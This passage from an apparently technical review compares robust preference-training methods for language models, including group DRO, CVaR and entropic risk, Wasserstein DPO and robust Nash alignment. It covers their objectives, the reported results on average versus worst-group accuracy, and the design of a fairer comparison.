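The second variant applies CVaR at 0.25 across the severity groups, using running averages of their losses. With equal starting weights, the adversary could multiply any group's weight by up to four, so it would put all the weight on the worst group, as in the original group DRO. With the 1:2:4:8 weights, it could still put all the weight on the medium- or high-severity group. This variant is therefore much closer to true group DRO. The main text describes both variants as risk over groups, but they reweight the losses of training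 prompts, which is a different kind of risk in the paper's own theory.

The appendix also derives a group objective that none of the eight policies in the main evaluation used. It applies the payoff form of entropic risk to $Z_e$, the policy's average payoff in severity group $e$. Horwitz and colleagues correctly warn that the opposite sign would favour the groups that already do well. The formula approaches the worst group's payoff only when risk aversion is strong, although they call it "exactly" the group DRO objective.

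The formula has a more basic problem in self-play, where a policy wins half the time against itself in every group and the two KL terms in the payoff cancel. Every $Z_e$ is then exactly one half, so only sampling noise can make the adversary change the groups' weights. Using the groups' losses avoids this problem, since the losses can differ even when the win rates don't.

### Evidence from other comparisons

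There appears to be no independent comparison from 2026 of group DRO, ambiguity-set training and tail-risk training on one benchmark. *TPO* comes closest, reporting both average and worst-group accuracy, but it tests no tail-risk method and proposes a competing method of its own. The table shows changes relative to DPO, in percentage points, on test data with no shift.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, average | Qwen 0.5B, worst group | LLaMA 1B, average | LLaMA 1B, worst group |
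|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | −2.06 | +3.58 | −4.59 | −5.19 |
| Wasserstein DPO | −2.00 | +6.35 | −1.22 | −2.02 |
| Group adversary only | −1.97 | −0.51 | +0.28 | +0.83 |

On Qwen, Wasserstein DPO loses 2 points on average but gains more than 6 in the worst group, which is the expected trade-off. The group adversary loses almost as much on average without improving the worst group. On LLaMA, Wasserstein DPO does worse than DPO on both measures, while the group adversary does slightly better on both. A small drop in average performance therefore doesn't guarantee better worst-group performance, and which method looks best depends on the model.

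Under a combined shift in groups, prompts and labels, Wasserstein DPO's average accuracy on Qwen was 1.6 points above DPO's. The effect of robust training on average accuracy therefore also depends on the test data, and a method that loses accuracy on data similar to its training data may gain some on the data users actually send.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) measures the benefit of protection more precisely, in small games whose preference probabilities the researchers set themselves. The robust method lets an adversary alter these probabilities within a given radius. At a radius of 0.2, the ordinary Nash policy levels off about 0.032 below the best possible worst-case value, while the robust policy comes within 0.0014 of it. The robust method optimizes this worst-case value directly, so the comparison shows how far ordinary training falls short of it, but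 not how much performance the robust policy loses when the original probabilities are correct. The paper states that the experiments do not verify its theoretical guarantees.

None of the papers discussed so far reports that a laboratory used one of these methods to train a released model. Laboratories often publish only part of their training recipes, so it is unknown whether any of them has used these methods in practice.

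### A comparison that would decide the matter

A fair comparison needs one starting policy and equally careful tuning, like the earlier experiment on reweighting, but it also needs equal numbers of generated responses and judgements. It would include ordinary training, fixed group weights, adaptive group weights, an ambiguity set over pairs, CVaR over a policy's own responses, and risk over opponents. Any method that used eight opponents would need a neutral control with eight. The policies compared would also need similar KL divergences from the reference, because the risk-sensitive IPO policies of Horwitz and colleagues drifted slightly farther from it than the neutral ones.

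The evaluation would need groups absent from every method's training data. The severity strata don't qualify because, although their prompts were new, the training data covered the same kinds of harm. Researchers could leave one harm category or all of one country's annotators out of training, then test on that group as well as the named ones. Human raters, or at least a judge not used in training, would score the responses, and the test would include both ordinary and dangerous requests.

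For each method, the researchers would vary $\alpha$, $\tau$ or the radius and plot average performance against tail performance. This would show whether one method protects the tail better than another for the same drop in average performance. To support a claim that a method does not lower average performance, they would set a limit on the drop in advance, such as one percentage point, and show that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below it.

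Such a test would also need many more prompts. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the error margins for entropic and neutral IPO combine to about 15.5 points if they are independent. If those margins come from sampling 100 prompts, reducing the combined margin to 3 points would take about 2,700 prompts in each stratum.
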